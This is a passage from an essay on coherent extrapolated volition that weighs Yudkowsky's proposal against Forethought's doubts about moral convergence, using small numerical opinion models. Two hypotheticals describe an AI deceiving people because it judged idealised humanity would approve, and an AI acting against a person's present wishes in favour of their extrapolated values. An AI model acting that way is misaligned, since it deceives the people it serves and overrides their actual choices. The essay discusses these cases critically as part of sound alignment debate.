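Yudkowsky doesn't want a fixed rule because it would make the programmers' mistakes permanent, so he starts from humanity's collective wishes rather than each individual's. He argues that people who deliberate collectively can decide to leave individuals alone, but if the AI acts on each person's wishes separately, nobody can redesign the rules for how individuals affect each other.

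His argument gives a reason to allow changes, but it doesn't show that the changes will be improvements. People who reflect by a certain rule may approve of that rule just because they are using it. For example, someone whose rule is never to change their mind will keep that rule every time they reconsider it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to rely on an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc, but each roughly matches something in the models.

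**Spread** is high when a wish is unpredictable. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because of true randomness, unknown facts or calculations nobody can carry out. The closest quantity in the models is the variance in final opinions when the same person reflects many times. Averaging those opinions would hide the spread. If half of Anna's simulated reflections end at 0 and half at 1, the average is 0.5, a view none of them reached. When spread is high, Yudkowsky would have the AI leave people's options open.

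**Muddle** is self-contradiction. If Fred would refuse a banana when he has one and complain when he doesn't, nothing the AI does will satisfy him. In the models, this is an update rule with no fixed point, so opinions cycle for ever. A similar cycle appears in *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026), where a language model repeatedly reviewed its own answers about patients' tumours. After ten rounds most answers had settled, but in 24 cases at least one kept changing. In one case, the model switched between two descriptions of how far a tumour had spread. Muddle can also be an unnoticed conflict between a person's commitments, which lowers the coherence score in the models of reflective equilibrium.

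**Distance** is how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person as they are now, and how far the extrapolation departs from firm steps. Anna would readily accept a short-distance wish once it was explained. A medium-distance wish would take long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to her. Roughly, an opinion within Anna's confidence bound is a short distance away. One outside it may still be reachable through a series of acceptable steps, as when the first of five people on a line moved from 0 to 0.5 with a bound of 0.25. The match between the bound and distance is imperfect because a small change of opinion can need a very long explanation.

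Yudkowsky wants these measures to limit positive actions more than vetoes. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The models support this distinction between agreeing on a target and agreeing on what to rule out. Three people who end at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 don't agree on a target, but they all reject everything above 0.9. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips, even if they agree on little else. A veto is weaker if reflection works like a random walk, because people's values may eventually drift so far that they no longer agree even on what to rule out.

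### Choices that the designer can't avoid

Averaging would give an extrapolation procedure the agreement it needs, but whoever sets the trust weights would determine what people agree on. If all three friends use the same weights, they agree after one round. When everyone puts 80% of their trust in Anna and 10% in each of the others, they settle on giving away 5.6% of their income. With 80% in Chloe instead, they settle on 25.2%. By adjusting the weights, a designer can produce any figure between 2% and 30%.

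Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea of giving more weight to people who are wise and kind. If programmers choose the standard of wisdom, he says, they are taking over the world by proxy, and if people judge their own wisdom, the most self-assured might gain the most power. He would instead extrapolate everyone towards being wiser. Equal weights still require a decision about whom to include. He would begin with the humans alive now and let their extrapolated wishes alone decide whether to include chimpanzees.

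The designer also has to decide whether people reflect apart or together. Separate reflection gives better evidence of what each person would conclude, while conversation lets people correct each other's mistakes and may make them kinder, as Yudkowsky hopes. One compromise is to run both and compare the results. If people agree only when they talk, their agreement depends on the conversation, so the designer has to justify its schedule and rules separately.

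The order of the two main steps can matter as much. *CEV* (short for coherent extrapolated volition), a forum post, argues that agreement becomes harder the further people extrapolate, and suggests finding humanity's shared wishes first, then extrapolating those. Suppose reflection turns every leaning into a firm conviction, so anyone above 0.5 ends at 1 and anyone below 0.5 ends at 0. Anna and Ben start at 0.4 and Chloe at 0.9.

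- If they reflect first, they end at 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33.
- If they average first, they start from 0.57, and reflection takes that to 1.

Averaging before or after reflection would give the same result if reflection just moved everyone halfway towards the same point. Averaging first also keeps mistakes that better information would have removed. For example, if most people wrongly believe that the diamond is in box A, their shared wish is for box A.

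A designer who doesn't like the first result may be tempted to try other settings. In groups with a confidence bound, a change of one point turned consensus into a split and a change of another point restored it, so the designer could easily find a setting that gives the desired result. Yudkowsky would allow a few attempts, perhaps three, but would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen. If each version had an independent 20% chance of producing agreement by accident, the chance that at least one did so would be 49% with three versions and 97% with sixteen. It would be safer to fix the range of settings in advance and report how many of them lead to agreement.

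We can test whether the outcome of reflection depends on its starting point by running it from many randomly chosen ones. If 300 separate reflections all end in the same place, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such starting points lead elsewhere. This estimate applies only to the kinds of starting point and method tested. If one language model ran all 300 reflections, they might agree because of that model's bias.

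Some recent proposals try to do without convergence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to help people flourish without assuming that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) starts from a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which are useful for almost any goal. It points out that extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence, since it means working out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

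This standard would still forbid some things that people might agree on. An AI that followed extrapolated wishes would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of a kind deception, but *Position*'s standard forbids this whatever people would want. That protects people from a mistaken extrapolation, but it means the designers have made at least one moral choice themselves. Agreement on useful means also leaves open what people should do with them, and that question matters more as the means become plentiful.

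### Would reflection bring people together?

Forethought doubts that reflection would lead most people with power to agree on the correct view and act on it. If there is no objective moral truth, people might still agree after idealising their values. But to idealise them, each person would have to decide how much weight to give intuitions and simplicity, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Forethought sees no reason why people who make these choices differently should end up with the same values.

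They would also have to agree on many details. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure need to decide which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. If Anna and Ben had an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each of 50 such questions, they would have only an 8% chance of agreeing on all of them. That chance would be higher if a few principles settled most of the questions, because the answers would then not be independent.

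The convergent morality thesis is the opposing view that a substantial share of possible minds, including ours, would reach roughly the same values after reflection. This doesn't require moral realism, since shared psychology could produce the convergence.

Part of the case comes from how reflection seems to work now. People who think a moral question through often reach answers they would have accepted earlier if they had heard the reasons. They also tend to defer to someone who has thought about a question for longer and already knows the arguments they would make. Neither habit would make much sense if reflection led people in random directions. Both habits are stronger in ethics than in matters of taste, but weaker than in mathematics.

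Social life may also push values toward convergence. A society that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only staples would both have reason to ban theft. But they would agree only about means, and would still disagree about what to make. A supporter of the thesis could reply that human morality has moved beyond the purposes it evolved to serve, so reflection must do more than find better means to fixed ends. A sceptic could answer that people who reflect today share a culture and want each other's approval, which would produce the same pattern.

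Forethought's random walk has no pull in any direction, while the convergent morality thesis requires an attractor that draws people in from many starting points. A simple model can combine random steps with an attractor. Suppose Anna and Ben start with the same opinion. In every round, each takes a random step with a standard deviation of 1 and moves a fixed share of the way towards the same attractor.

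| Pull towards the attractor | Typical gap after 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 141 | Grows without limit |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Any steady pull, however weak, eventually stops people from drifting further apart. But after 100 rounds, the typical gap is 9 with a 1% pull and 14 with none, so a pull that weak is hard to detect at first. Humanity has done so little moral reflection that people who expect values to converge and people who don't can both explain today's level of agreement.

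The pull alone doesn't decide the matter, because a gap of 10 may or may not count as agreement. The convergent morality thesis claims only rough agreement, which may be enough if a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one. But Forethought thinks that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even if two people roughly agree, the future one of them prefers could lose most of that value by the other's standards.

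Yudkowsky's proposal requires only that humans agree with each other, which Forethought finds less plausible than it sounds. Shared human preferences would have to be specific enough to settle every detail, even though other kinds of minds would settle those details differently. Forethought thinks it more likely that either something in the world leads many kinds of minds to agree or even humans end up disagreeing. Still, the possibility isn't absurd, because biology does give people some quite specific shared responses, such as a liking for sweet food.

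Extrapolation avoids one of Forethought's doubts because it doesn't require people to act on their reflective values themselves. Someone who suspects that endless ethical thought would undermine the case for buying their partner a birthday present will probably buy it anyway. An AI acting on that person's extrapolated values might not buy it. It would then be following a view the person would have reached after reflection, even though it goes against what they want now.

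Forethought is more hopeful about partial agreement followed by trade. If most people wanted a familiar kind of good society and a minority wanted as much total happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its values. The plan could fail if some groups threatened to create what others most want to prevent. People who have reflected for longer may be better at making such threats.
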